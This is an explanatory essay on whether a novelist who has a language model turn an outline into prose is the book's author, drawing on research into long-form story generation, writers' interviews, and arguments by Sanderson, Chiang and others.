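# Authors' objections to generative AI in fiction, and the line between drafting help and authorship

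## How a language model is used to write fiction

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound in response to instructions. The kind most relevant to novelists is the large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. ChatGPT and Claude both run on LLMs. Novelists use them for jobs that range from checking spelling to drafting an entire book, and since about 2022 writers have argued over which of those jobs a novelist can give to an LLM and still be the author of the book.

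Many professional writers, and the organisations that represent them, distinguish drafting help from authorship by who writes the prose. In their view, a person who gives a model a rough outline and receives finished chapters has not written the book. Other novelists use models openly, some only for research and some to write sentences. Much of the disagreement is about what happens between the instruction and the finished page.

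### What a model does with a prompt

A prompt is the instruction a person gives to a model, together with any attached material, such as a paragraph to correct or forty pages of notes. The model converts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. It adds one token and repeats the calculation on the longer string. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, a primer from a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that models produce long texts by repeating this step. A chapter takes several thousand repetitions. A model trained only to predict the next token tends to continue a text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, which is why a novelist can ask for a scene and get one.

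Always picking the most likely token can make prose formulaic, so developers leave some randomness in the choice. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* notes that the same question may therefore produce different answers. A prompt narrows the range of possible wordings but doesn't determine a single one, so a writer who sends the same request for a scene five times can expect five different scenes.

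A language model produces text word by word, but it can plan how a sentence will end before writing its first word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of a Claude model while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The word "rabbit" was active inside the model before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit"; when they inserted "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The experiment concerned only a couplet, though, and a novel needs a much larger plan, which is usually included in the prompt.

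### From a 600-word outline to a 90,000-word novel

Outline-to-prose generation means giving a model a story plan and having it write the finished text. For example, a writer might have a 600-word outline for a crime novel set in a fishing port. A harbour pilot comes home to bury her father and discovers that the log of a trawler lost in 1974 was forged. The outline names five characters and gives half a dozen turning points and the ending.

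The writer pastes her 600-word synopsis into a model and asks for thirty chapter summaries of 200 words each. The model returns 6,000 words and invents most of the added material, including an insurance clerk, a second boat and a flooded cellar. She rejects two chapters, asks for replacements, and moves the discovery of the forgery from chapter 4 to chapter 9. She then asks the model to divide each chapter into three scenes, with a few lines on who is present and what changes.

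The model then drafts the ninety scenes one at a time, at about 1,000 words each. Every prompt contains the outline, the plan for that scene, style notes and a summary of the story so far. She accepts most scenes on the first attempt, but for perhaps one in five she asks for another version, with a note such as "less weather, and let him lie to her for longer". When the draft is complete, she has the model look for contradictions, reads the whole book, cuts some repeated phrases and rewrites the last page. If her own wording replaces 4,500 words in all, the other 85,500, or 95% of the novel, remain as the model wrote them.

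One line of the writer's outline reads, "Pilot confronts the harbourmaster, who admits her father signed the false log." Those twelve words become a chapter of 3,000 words. The outline doesn't specify where the two characters meet, how long the harbourmaster denies it, what he does with his hands, or which of the pilot's remarks makes him give way. The model supplied these details unless the writer specified them in a later prompt or changed them afterwards. The writer supplied the event and its place in the plot, and chose between versions.

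The sequence can also run without anyone choosing or editing. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, built a system that takes a story idea and a target length, produces a chapter plan with a word count for each chapter, and then writes the chapters in order. The prompt for a new chapter contains none of the earlier prose, although the model can search or reread it. What the prompt does contain is a compact record of the story:

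- the present situation of each character, including what that character knows;
- past events that may still affect the plot;
- promises to the reader that remain open, such as a planted clue or an unanswered question.

After each chapter, the model updates the record. With a cheap model, a novel of roughly 100,000 words took an average of 259 calls and cost $1.32.

Working in pieces is practical because models can miss the requested length when they write a long story all at once. When Wan and Chen requested a 10,000-word story in a single call, only 21% of first attempts by one model, and 74% by another, came within a fifth of that length. Keeping a record does not prevent every contradiction. Another model, acting as judge, reported about seven contradictions per 10,000 words towards the end of the longest novels, so an editor still has a good deal to do.

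In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to generate 325 books with ten models, starting from a detailed outline and producing the text in successive segments with a running summary. The books averaged 49,000 words, but those from one Gemini model averaged 88,000, the same as the human-written books in the comparison. Ten people rated a subset of the books. Their average scores were above 4 out of 5 for coherence and fluency, and lower but still favourable for qualities such as engagement and surprise. The test was small, but it suggests that language models can now easily produce a readable text of novel length.

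### Working on an existing manuscript

Many writers start with more than a bare outline. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, an article for writers about the publishing business, describes authors who load everything they have on a troubled book into the model, including drafts and notes, and work through it in a series of conversations. They might start with "We need to fix the plot hole in Chapter 4", then work on a better ending, then on the pacing throughout. Other authors do something closer to entering a single prompt and getting a finished novel, which Friedman argues is how people who do not pay for these tools may picture the process.

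Suppose the harbour novel had begun this way, as 60,000 words of the writer's own with an incoherent middle. The model might suggest three ways to fix chapter 4 and leave her to write one of them, or it might write the fix itself and she might paste it in. Both can happen in the same chat within ten minutes, so an outsider who knows only that a novelist "used Claude" knows very little about who worded the book.

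In *Fiction writers are piling into AI*, James Yu, co-founder of the fiction-writing platform Sudowrite, tells Copple that his customers use it in different ways. One large group writes in romance subgenres whose readers get through several books a day, and uses Sudowrite to put together whole novels as fast as possible. Another large group uses it to develop characters and talk through plot problems, and keeps almost none of the words it generates. The rest fall somewhere in between. Yu has a product to sell, but he has little reason to invent the first group, whose method he likens to fast fashion.

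Writers can find it hard to keep their own voice when they work in conversation with a model. *TombWriter* (2026), a paper on a co-writing tool, reviews earlier studies of professional writers. Those who tried a system called Wordcraft valued it for brainstorming but had this problem. Playwrights in a seven-month study insisted that the creative effort had remained theirs, and most eventually rejected the technology for actual playwriting.

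### From experiments to whole books

Early attempts were modest, and some were meant to fail. The science fiction writer Ken Liu trained a model only on his own stories and novels. One writer's work is far too little text to train a model well, and Liu told NPR (*AI is contentious among authors*, 2024) that the output was mostly gibberish. He used some of it in a short story published in 2020.

By 2022 researchers had made the outline method work on a small scale. *Re3* (2022) describes a system that used GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, to turn a premise into a setting, characters and a numbered outline, and then into passages of story. Its outlines were too vague for longer work, so *DOC* (2022), two months later, added further layers of detail before drafting. Meanwhile, independent authors were trying commercial tools to write faster. In a report quoted by Longreads,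 the journalist Josh Dzieza describes a novelist named Lepp, whose program kept giving her characters swords although her magical version of Florida had hardly any.

More ambitious projects followed ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022. Stephen Marche told The Creative Penn (2023) that he produced *Death of an Author* using blocks of ChatGPT text that he ran through Sudowrite. The same year, Sudowrite launched Story Engine, which Yu promoted as able to draft "an entire novel in just a weekend". Yu received death threats, and he also told Copple that new subscriptions reached record levels at the height of the outrage.

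Writers who want to draft whole books with a language model now do so routinely. The romance writer Coral Hart says in The Straits Times' *370 books in 20 months* (2026) that she needed two or three prompts for a paragraph when she began in early 2025, but can now draft an entire book in one sequence. Yu thinks general-purpose models have become worse at fiction as their developers train them for office work and coding. Sudowrite tries to reverse some of this by fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on a chosen set of texts. Readers also use language models to generate fiction. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language chatbot conversations and found that over a third involved generating fiction, including roleplay and fan fiction.

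### Six test cases

"Using AI" covers too many practices to be judged as one thing, and novelists object to some far more than others. In a survey reported in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 97% of novelists were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, while 30% felt that way about using it to look up general facts. Six cases show the range of uses.

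| Case | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects spelling and grammar | Writes the book |
| 2 | Helps with brainstorming | Writes all the prose |
| 3 | Supplies a detailed plot and characters | Writes all the prose |
| 4 | Rewrites the sentences of a draft | Writes that draft |
| 5 | Writes a draft | Rewrites it sentence by sentence |
| 6 | Turns an outline into prose | Writes the outline and edits the prose lightly |

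The crime writer Ajay Chowdhury is a clear example of case 2. He told Gulf Today's *The authors who admit to using AI* (2026) that he had asked ChatGPT how a captive might escape a killer's trap with only fertiliser and gardening tools. He discards about 95% of the suggestions he gets and writes the novels himself. Chris Anderson, a non-fiction author who turned to novels, came closer to case 3. An AI platform moved his opening scene from a corporate meeting room to a karaoke bar. He liked the idea and told NPR that he wrote the scene without using any of the generated text. The first version of the harbour novel is case 6.

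The case numbers do not form a simple scale from acceptable to unacceptable. In case 3 the model supplies the story and the person writes the sentences, while in case 6 it is largely the other way round, so people who think authorship lies in the story will rank the two cases differently from people who think it lies in the sentences. Cases 4 and 5 differ in whether the person or the model went first, but the finished pages may look much the same. A single novel can also include several cases, with spelling corrections in chapter 2 and a wholly generated chapter 30.

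### The parties

The Authors Guild, an American non-profit that campaigns for writers, runs Human Authored, a certification mark for books with human-written text. Its chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, says in Friedman's *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification* that the Guild created the scheme because members asked for it. The Society of Authors, which represents writers in Britain, offers the mark there. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association (SFWA) has adopted a strict policy against AI for its Nebula Awards.

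Publishing contracts normally include a warranty of originality, the author's promise that the manuscript is their own original work. Literary agents, who sell manuscripts to publishers, stake their reputations on that promise being true. Publishers and agents have begun to use AI detectors, software that estimates whether a model wrote a passage, and Friedman expects more of them to do so. Much of the reported rapid production of books with LLMs takes place on Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing, which lets writers sell books without an agent or a publisher.

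The novelists who use the tools openly hardly share a position. In *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, published in The Yale Review, the literary novelist Christopher Sorrentino describes drafts that he had come to regard as failures. The Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk said on stage that she asked a model what music her characters would listen to, and after a backlash issued a statement that she used it only for research. Anthony Horowitz, author of the Alex Rider series, told Gulf Today that he feels no shame about using ChatGPT for research but "would never put two words from AI next to one another". His view of who should write the sentences is much closer to the Authors Guild's than to Hart's.

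## The argument that prompting is commissioning, not writing

The writer of the harbour novel supplied an outline, asked for changes and chose between versions. Brandon Sanderson, the fantasy novelist and author of the *Mistborn* and *Stormlight Archive* series, does much the same for the illustrations in his books, and he doesn't consider himself their artist. Winter Is Coming's *Brandon Sanderson has 'a bone to pick' with AI 'artists'* quotes a TikTok video in which he shows a piece by the illustrator Ben McSweeney and says he would never put his own name on it as the artist. He says he gave McSweeney the prompt, and adds, "I commissioned it, I pushed him on it, but it's his art." People who type prompts and call themselves AI artists do claim that credit. According to *Brandon Sanderson weighs in on ongoing AI debate*, he ended the video by telling such a person, "you might be an art director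 to a machine".

Sanderson means this to cover writing as well as pictures. As a set of premises, the argument runs:

1. Whoever commissions a work to a brief is not its author, however good the brief and however many corrections follow.
2. A person who prompts a model for prose stands where the commissioner stands.
3. So that person is not the author of the prose.

He also says that art directing doesn't give anyone "ownership" of a piece. He presumably means credit, because a client can buy a picture and all the rights to it without having drawn it.

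The argument applies equally to writing. In *DALL-E and the re-creation of the artist*, Strader recalls giving two street poets the prompt "robot apocalypse" and takes no credit for the poems they wrote.

Coral Hart's method comes close to a pure commission. She told the news agency AFP, in an interview that The Straits Times republished, that she defines the concept, style, characters and chapter outlines, and that her system then generates the book. Models also do the developmental editing, followed by another pass for dropped plot threads and characters whose eye colour has changed. A human proofreader does some rewriting at the end. Sanderson pushed McSweeney himself, but Hart has automated much of that work.

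Hart compares using AI to hiring ghostwriters. In a Guardian article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026), she says that some authors already employ upwards of twelve ghostwriters each, because Amazon favours frequent new books. She thinks AI removes "the friction and the time" but keeps the human involved. This is a fair point about how the business already worked, but it doesn't answer Sanderson, because a novelist who hires ghostwriters is also commissioning.

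### Three meanings of "author"

Ghostwritten celebrity novels may cast doubt on the first premise, since the celebrity is plainly the author in some sense. "Author" has at least three meanings here: the person who settles the wording, the person named on the cover, and the person who answers for the book by signing the warranty of originality and taking the blame if a page turns out to be libellous or copied. For most novels one person is all three, so nobody needs to say which is meant.

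Stephen Marche's *Death of an Author* shows how someone can be a book's creator without writing most of its words. Software generated about 95% of the novella's text, and it was published under the name Aidan Marchine. In *Death of an Author Prophesies the Future of AI Novels*, Marche calls himself the creator of the book, "100 percent", but also says that he didn't create the words. He defends the novella in interviews as his own work, and he compared himself to a hip-hop producer when he spoke to The Creative Penn.

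| Book | Who made the text | Who is named | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghostwritten novel | The ghostwriter | The client | The client |
| *Death of an Author* | Mostly software | Aidan Marchine | Marche |
| Harbour novel, drafted from the outline | The model, for 95% of the words | The writer | The writer |

Sanderson's argument concerns the first meaning. He says of McSweeney that "he did the art", and infers from that who should sign it. Read this way, the first premise is almost true by definition, because commissioning a text means having someone else make it. Cases are harder to judge when the person who gives the brief also makes some of the text.

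### Ghostwriters, co-writers and directors

Ghostwriting is an exception to the usual rule that a book names its writer as the author, but the ghostwriter still wrote the book. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) notes that, intuitively, the creator of any text would be its declared author, but that practice sometimes differs. A reader who learns that a ghostwriter produced a celebrity's novel will say that the celebrity didn't write it, and will be right, even though the ghostwriter agreed to the arrangement and was paid.

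*The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work* points out that readers of a ghostwritten memoir correctly assume that its subject reviewed drafts and corrected the record. The subject also lived the life the memoir describes. A novel has no such record to correct, so a client who brings only an idea for one contributes less than a memoir's subject does.

James Patterson, the American thriller writer, is the best-known case of a novelist who writes outlines for other people to turn into prose. He told Writer's Digest's *The WD Interview* that all but one of the ideas for his co-written books had been his. Gover reports in *She wrote what he said* that Patterson's co-writer Kathryn Fox, in a talk, put his outlines at 70 to 80 pages for a paperback of 350 to 450, or about 20% of the finished length. At that ratio, a 90,000-word novel would need an outline of 18,000 words. The harbour novel had 600,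 less than 1%.

Patterson also stays involved after the outline. According to Gulf News' *James Patterson*, his co-writers send him pages about every two weeks, and he then produces one to five new drafts. Other accounts give two to seven, and they differ on who does the work. In Penguin (2016) he says "we" do the later drafts, whereas in a 2012 interview quoted in San Marcos Record's *Answers to Go* he says "I'll do" them. If he rewrites a book seven times himself, much of the text is his, but if he only sends notes on seven drafts, he may have written very little of it.

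A co-writer can also write much of the outline. Mark Sullivan, another of Patterson's co-writers, largely wrote the outline of *Private Berlin* himself, according to Gulf News. In *What I Learned from James Patterson* (Publishers Weekly, 2012), Sullivan describes the eight weeks they spent on it, with Patterson pushing him throughout.

None of this refutes the first premise. When Patterson redrafts, he is more than a commissioner, and his co-writers' names appear on the cover with his. The premise would fully apply to him if he handed over an outline, accepted the draft and published it under his name alone.

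Film directors look like a stronger counterexample. In *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, a paper in the philosophy of art, Cross notes that people generally hold a director responsible for a film even though others light it, shoot it and design the sets. Defenders of AI writing use this comparison. Professor Synapse, replying to Sanderson in *You Are Still The Art*, concedes that someone who enters one prompt and takes the result is a client, but argues that someone who directs the model throughout resembles a film director.

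Comparing a prompter to a film director has two problems. A director is on set while the actors work and can stop a take halfway through a line, whereas the person who commissions the film is usually a producer or a studio. Film credits also separate directing from writing. "Directed by" is an honourable credit, but it doesn't mean the director wrote the script, so the comparison would entitle a careful prompter to a directing credit and leave no one credited as the writer.

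The art world gives credit more freely. Cross mentions the sculptor Jeff Koons, who has admitted to relying entirely on assistants for the technical work and calls himself the "idea person", yet galleries show the results as his. Patterson claims a similar tradition, telling Adweek that he runs something like a studio of fresco painters. So the first premise is false as a general rule about who counts as the artist. Novels have a different convention. According to Digital Watch's *Will AI turn novel-writing into a collaborative process*, readers tend to assume that the named author of a Booker Prize winner wrote all of it, though they accept that a room of writers produces a television series. But Patterson's sales suggest that thriller readers have already relaxed this convention.

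### Whether the model's part leaves the prompter as author

There are two reasons Sanderson shouldn't sign McSweeney's picture. Signing it would take credit away from the man who drew it, and it would falsely imply that Sanderson drew it himself. Only the second reason applies to a model's prose, since a language model is not a person (or at least few people in this dispute think it is).

Defenders of the prompter can therefore argue by elimination that if the model can't be the author and the developer isn't, only the user is left. *Creativity in AI* (2024), a survey, sets out the case against the developer, who creates only the potential for a text and not the text itself. It cites the analogy that nobody would hold a knife manufacturer more responsible for a murder than the person who used the knife. Vlaad (2024), in *A portrait of the artist as a young algorithm*, suggests that developers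 may have authored an image generator as a work of art in itself, but this is a separate claim from authorship of each picture.

The elimination works only if every text must have an author, which is not guaranteed. The survey's other argument for the user is that users are best placed to create and promote the work, and so should have the incentive to do it. That may be a good reason to give someone the rights in a text, but it has no bearing on who worded it. Legal systems also allocate those rights differently. University of Liverpool's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (2026) notes that US law requires a human author, while UK law can attribute an author to a computer-generated work.

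Cross quotes the philosopher Claire Anscomb's view that AI systems can produce the features of an image non-accidentally without being artistically creative. If Anscomb is right, a well-made paragraph can have no author and still not be an accident. "Nobody wrote this novel" sounds odd because, until recently, a coherent novel was proof that somebody had written it.

### Repeated prompting

Few novelists who use models send one brief and accept whatever comes back. In *is the AI the artist?*, Pinto grants that a person who only describes a picture looks like an art director, but argues that someone who keeps prompting goes beyond anything an art director could ask of an artist. One contributor to the discussion at *Can AI let me see Karl Marx?* (2022), a philosophy blog post, describes prompting as narrowing what a work could mean and then selecting the result that fits. On this account,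 the prompter resembles a fashion photographer who asks for a fierce look and picks the best frame.

Pinto is right that a user can get a fortieth revision from a model when an illustrator would have quit. But Sanderson pushed McSweeney for revisions too, and asking for more would not have made Sanderson the illustrator. The number of revisions depends more on how long the illustrator or model will keep working than on the role of the person asking. *AI Art is Inverted Patronage* describes the usual sequence, in which the user asks, judges a finished output and asks again, with hardly any way to intervene while the piece is being made.

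A better measure is how much of the wording each instruction determines. The writer of the harbour novel asked for another version of about eighteen of her ninety scenes. Her note "less weather, and let him lie to her for longer" changed what happened in a scene and how it felt, but it didn't determine the wording of any sentence. If she had requested five versions of every scene, she would have read 450,000 words and made ninety choices, each accepting or rejecting about a thousand words at once. That would take a lot of labour and possibly a lot of taste, but it is a different activity from deciding what the sentences say. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) warns that the randomness in a model's output often gives its user an "illusion of control".

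Dictation is at the other extreme. Rye, in *Writing Has Never Been About the Hand That Holds the Pen*, cites Henry James, who dictated his novels to typists, as evidence that authorship doesn't depend on who does the physical writing. This is true, and the example helps show where the second premise fails, because James's instructions contained the words. If a novelist tells a model to change "angry" to "sullen" and cut the next sentence, she is dictating a revision, and the resulting wording is hers.

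Sanderson says that the prompter isn't making the art "no matter how good your prompts". He is wrong about a prompt that already contains the story's sentences. Most prompts for fiction contain far less than that, and getting a 3,000-word chapter from a twelve-word outline is close to pure commissioning.

### The comparison with photography

Defenders of AI writing cite photography most often as a precedent. Abbott, in *Every generation calls it cheating*, recalls that painters dismissed the camera from 1839 onwards and that critics denied for decades that a mechanism could produce art. Those critics lost the argument, and the MIT Press Reader's *The Prompt Engineer Is the Artist of Our Age* predicts the same outcome for language models and proposes that prompting may become an artistic medium of its own. Aesthetics for Birds, a philosophy of art blog, argues that the art lies in the query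 and in the choice of which image to keep, just as a photographer shows only the frames she approves of.

In his keynote speech *The Hidden Cost of AI Art*, Sanderson (2026) lists the critics who were wrong about photography, film and video games, and worries that he may be making the same mistake. His answer is based on what writing a book does to the writer, which is a separate argument from the one about McSweeney.

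Critics usually reply that defenders have misread the precedent of photography. *Comparing AI Prompts to Button-Pushing on a Camera* argues that pressing the button never made a photographer the author of a photograph. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted by O'Reilly, suspects that early photography didn't look like an artistic medium because few choices were apparent, and that people gradually discovered how many there were. Photographers choose where to stand, which lens to use, how the light falls and when to release the shutter. Cross adds that a photographer who puts a filter on a lens could in principle know exactly how the picture will change, whereas an artist who asks a generator for a "photorealistic" image can know only roughly what will come back.

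Cross slightly overstates the contrast. A street photographer doesn't control a stranger's expression, and a developer can turn off the randomness in a model so that the same prompt returns much the same text each time. Even then, the writer has to read the chapter to find out what is in it, whereas a photographer can usually see roughly what she will get by looking through the viewfinder first. So the difference in control is real but one of degree, and better tools could narrow it.

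Even if the photography analogy holds completely, it doesn't show that the prompter wrote the book. Photographers won recognition for photography, not for painting. If prompting follows the same path, it will become an art with its own name and standards. The analogy therefore counts against Sanderson's wider claim that a prompter is no artist, but not against his narrower claim that she didn't make the thing she asked for.

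### One outline, three ways to get a novel

In a thought experiment, the writer sends her 600-word outline to a ghostwriter, a model and a librarian. The ghostwriter returns a novel after six months. The model drafts every scene without further instructions and produces a novel over a weekend. The librarian recalls a little-known novel from 1983 in which a harbour pilot comes home to bury her father and discovers a forged trawler log, with the same turning points and ending as the outline. All three texts are identical, word for word.

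She did not write the novel the librarian brought her, which existed decades before she thought of the story. Yet several claims people make on the prompter's behalf are also true of her. She had the idea on her own, and the book fits it. If the librarian had brought five candidates, she would have picked the best. Having the idea and choosing the text are therefore not enough to make someone its author, even if she does both well.

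Unlike the librarian's novel, the ghostwriter's and the model's exist because someone asked for them. That person has a real claim to have brought the book about. But a publisher who commissions a biography has the same claim, and no one thinks the publisher wrote it.

Suppose instead that the text the librarian found was the output of a program that somebody left running last year, that the program chose its own premises, and that no one had ever read the text. No person worded it, so nobody's claim competes with hers, but she still didn't write it by finding it. If the absence of another author doesn't make someone who finds a text its author, it can't by itself make someone who requests a text its author.

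Sanderson's video is persuasive partly because McSweeney, the illustrator, is a real person who deserves credit, and that reason doesn't apply when a model does the work. If she puts her name on the 1983 novel, she wrongs the person who wrote it. If she puts it on the ghostwriter's novel, she relies on an agreement with them. If she puts it on the model's novel, she displaces no individual author's name, leaving aside the writers whose books were used to train the model. Any complaint about her name on the cover has to come from someone else, such as a reader who believed she wrote the book.

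The librarian case may also be closer to some real uses of AI than it sounds. Cross argues that many artists use image generators to explore how a system represents the world, and that the work of art is then the search itself, with the pictures serving as records of it. He also cites Marcel Duchamp, who signed a factory-made urinal and submitted it to an exhibition as *Fountain*. Duchamp gets the credit for *Fountain*, though nobody thinks he made the urinal. A novelist could likewise treat a model's prose as found material, but she would then have to present it as found.

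The argument applies most fully to test case 6, in which the model turns an outline into prose. In case 5 the writer rewrites a draft she commissioned sentence by sentence, as Patterson says he has done with some books, and her claim to authorship grows as she rewrites more. In case 4 she wrote the draft and commissioned the revision, so her claim depends on how much of her wording is left. In case 3 the model supplies the plot and she writes the prose, as Patterson's co-writers do, which makes her the maker of the text. Cases 1 and 2 involve no commissioned prose. When a novel mixes several of these cases, the argument has to be applied chapter by chapter.

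Sanderson's argument also has a narrower conclusion than the anger around the subject might suggest. It shows only that the writer of the harbour novel didn't write most of its sentences. She did write the outline, and someone who thinks a novel is chiefly its story can accept the argument and still believe that she made the part that matters.

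## Whether authorship lies in the idea or in the sentences

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an essay for The New Yorker, Chiang (2024) argues that forming sentences is a fundamental part of telling a story in prose. He says that the people who often approach novelists with a great idea for a book, offering to share it for half the proceeds, regard that work as a nuisance. If he is right, the writer of the harbour novel can't claim that her outline was the part that mattered.

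### The argument from choices

Chiang argues that art results from making a lot of choices. A fiction writer chooses almost every word, consciously or unconsciously, so a 10,000-word story contains something like 10,000 choices, though he admits this is an oversimplification. A 100-word prompt contains about a hundred, and the model supplies the rest. It can take a kind of average of other writers' choices, which makes the prose bland, or imitate one writer, which makes it derivative. Either way, the person who wrote the prompt can't take credit for the choices left to the model.

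The harbour novel had a 600-word outline for 90,000 words of text, or one word of outline for every 150 words of text. That ratio is lower than the one in Chiang's own example, which is one to 100.

Someone who thinks authorship lies in the outline will answer that these few choices are the important ones, because it matters more to the novel that the pilot's father signed a false log than whether the harbourmaster looks "angry" or "sullen". Chiang thinks this confuses large choices with important ones, and that the artistry lies in how the large and small choices relate. For example, a novelist who writes the confrontation herself may find, two pages in, that the harbourmaster she has created would never confess. She then has to change the plot, or go back and make him a weaker man in chapter 3. If a model drafts the scene from her plan, it will write the confession, and she may never find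 out that the plan was wrong.

Chiang also called the fiction that models produced in 2024 "terrible". People have since rated whole generated books favourably, but his argument about credit doesn't depend on the prose being bad. If anything, the argument is stronger when the prose is good, because the more skilfully a model fills in a chapter, the more of the chapter's merit comes from choices the writer didn't make.

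### Why counting words is a poor measure

The ratio of one in 150 is open to several objections. The writer of the harbour novel also contributed 4,500 words of her own, which raises her share to about one word in eighteen, and she wrote notes on the scenes she sent back. Some words also matter more than others. Grammar determines many of them, while an instruction as short as "first person" affects almost every sentence in a book. And if authorship depended on the length of the prompt, she could strengthen her claim by pasting in forty pages of notes that had no effect on the result.

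Tim Boucher, who makes pictures with AI, objects that writing doesn't feel like one choice per word. When his own writing or painting goes well, he is hardly aware of choosing at all. Chiang already allows for this with the phrase "consciously or unconsciously", but the objection shows that the number of choices can't be all that matters. A sentence that comes to a novelist without deliberation is still hers because, unlike a sentence from a model, it came from her ear and her habits.

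The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, objects that Chiang overlooks how much a user can change a model's choices by prompting it repeatedly. How much control this gives a writer depends on how much text she chooses at a time. Picking the best of five versions of a 1,000-word scene settles only about as much as answering two or three yes-or-no questions. If the harbour novelist instead asks for five versions of each of the scene's seventy sentences, she reads the same 5,000 words but picks from 5<sup>70</sup> possible scenes, a number with 49 digits, which gives her far more control over the text.

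*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which discusses pictures, essays and other work made with AI, places authorship in determining the theme, the structure and the standards for judging the result. It argues that a person may do this consistently while delegating most of the execution, whereas another may enter many prompts and select from many results yet stay within the possibilities the system offers. Philosophers of art often set a similar condition. *Between Puppet and Actor* (2025), for example, describes an author as someone able to make conscious choices about what a work expresses and elicits, which need not mean choosing its words. A demanding planner could meet both tests, but the harbour novelist, who accepted about four scenes in five on the first attempt, would struggle to meet either.

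Chiang makes an exception for people who prompt extensively and discard most of the results. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, revising them repeatedly, to arrive at twenty for an exhibition, and Chiang doesn't object to calling him an artist. Chiang also imagines a program that needs 100,000 words of prompts to generate a novel of 100,000 different words. He says its user "could perhaps deserve to be called the author". He doubts that any company wants to build such a program, because the selling point of these products is that they produce far more than the user puts in.

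In an interview the following year, he explained the exception in terms of control. *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025) records his view that a good interface offers as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls, which is why a pilot's yoke moves in more ways than a steering wheel. It should also be predictable, so that a practised user knows what each operation will do. A short text prompt offers too few degrees of freedom, and its results are too hard to predict.

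Christopher Sorrentino comes close to the exception in a different way. He reports in The Yale Review that a story of about twenty pages came out of more than eighty pages of exchanges with GPT-2, an early model. For another story, he had a model produce some twenty versions of a family sitting down to a holiday meal, chose eight and revised them line by line. The eighty pages include the model's replies as well as his instructions, and Sorrentino doesn't want predictability. The model added a character called Lance without being asked to, and Sorrentino built much of the story around Lance's absence. His claim to the stories rests on the work he then did by hand on the structure, the dialogue and the individual sentences.

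### What writers feel they own

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, asked nine professional creative writers and nine non-professionals what made a text feel like their own. Each participant first wrote for 15 minutes with one of three prototypes. All three sent the story so far to GPT-3.5 and added a continuation of about 100 words. They differed only in presentation: one looked like a chat with a robot, one had menus and sliders, and one had a sparkling quill.

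The non-professionals tended to feel that a text was theirs if the ideas were. One of them compared the model to a book's editor, who doesn't become its author. The professionals tended to look at style and wording. A novelist and playwright felt he couldn't claim any of the result because the generated text was so unlike his own, and a short-story author suggested judging by how many words she had kept unchanged. Several people, most of them professionals, measured ownership by effort, and a poet said he needed to feel that he had "sweated it out". The playwright told a story about ready-made pancake batter that supposedly sold better once the maker told customers to add an egg, because the egg, though unnecessary, made the pancakes feel homemade.

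The study by Carrera and colleagues is weak evidence of a divide between amateurs and professionals. They name five non-professionals who stressed ideas and quote three professionals on wording, but they found so few differences between the two groups that they merged them for analysis. They think the interface mattered more, because people who used the chat version talked more about ideas even though the other versions could do everything it could. Nobody in the study turned an outline into chapters.

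The experiment included sliders labelled "Creativity" and "Verbosity" that did nothing. Some participants noticed, but others said that adjusting the sliders gave them more control over the text. A novelist may sincerely feel in control of a model's prose, but that feeling is weak evidence that she controlled it.

In *Fabula*, Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues (2026) worked with more experienced people and a more capable tool. Their team, mostly at Google DeepMind, built an app that plans a story scene by scene and then writes the script. They discussed it with 42 experts in one-hour interviews and three-hour writing sessions. Most of the experts worked in theatre, film or television, so their views may not carry over to novelists. A few who had edited the output extensively felt that it was theirs. Others pointed out that the model had produced most of the text, or felt that it lacked an authorial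 voice. A playwright said that "there is a difference between writing and creating text", and a television producer and screenwriter did not want to become "just a sort of arbiter of what is good or bad".

A freestyle rapper in the sessions raised a different worry. If a thousand other people gave the app similar prompts and got similar results, the rapper asked, "is that my story"? The worry applies more to a claim of authorship based on the premise than to one based on the sentences, because strangers are more likely to come up with the same premise. Many people could independently think of a harbour pilot who discovers a forged log, but no two of them would write the same chapter about it unaided.

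### What survives translation

A translator chooses every word of a 90,000-word novel but is not its author. If authorship depended only on small choices like these, her claim to it would be about as good as the novelist's. Someone who reads *Anna Karenina* in English has read Tolstoy, although Tolstoy chose none of the English words. Authorship seems to survive the replacement of every sentence, which looks like a serious problem for the view that it lies in the wording.

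But a translator works from finished sentences, not from an idea. Those sentences establish who enters the room first, what that person notices, what the other one avoids saying and where the chapter breaks off. If a publisher brings out the harbour novel in Portuguese, every word changes, yet the harbourmaster still denies everything for the same two pages and does the same thing with his hands. The model generated those details, and no translator could have recovered them from the twelve words in the outline.

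Everything that happens within a novel's scenes forms a large layer between its plot and its wording. Asking whether authorship lies in the idea or in the sentences tends to hide this layer. When a model turns an outline into prose, it supplies most of this layer as well as the wording, unless the writer's outline is far more detailed than a 600-word plan. So even people who care little for prose style may have reason to think that the harbour novelist didn't make most of her novel.

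The translator's case also shows why Chiang needs his claim that art requires choices at every scale. She makes many skilled choices, but each is constrained by a sentence that somebody else wrote, and her credit as translator reflects this. The novelist made both the large and the small choices, while the person who wrote only the outline made some of the large ones.

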